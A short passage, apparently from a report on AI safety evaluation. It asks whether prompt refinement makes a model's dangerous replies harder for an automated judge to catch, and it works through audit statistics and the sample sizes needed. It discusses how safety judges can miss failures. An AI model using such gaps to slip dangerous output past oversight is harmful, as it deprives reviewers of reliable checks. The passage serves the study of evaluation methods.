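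If the check is the weak point, refinement should make the remaining failures harder for the judge to catch. Finding that judges catch the same share of dangerous replies from refined prompts as from seed prompts would greatly weaken that view, but an audit needs many dangerous replies to establish this. The pharmacist found 24 from the refined prompt. The judge had caught 58% of them, but with so few replies the true share could be anywhere from about 38% to 78%. Narrowing that range to five percentage points either way would take about 375 dangerous replies, or more than 3,000 test questions at a failure rate of 12%.
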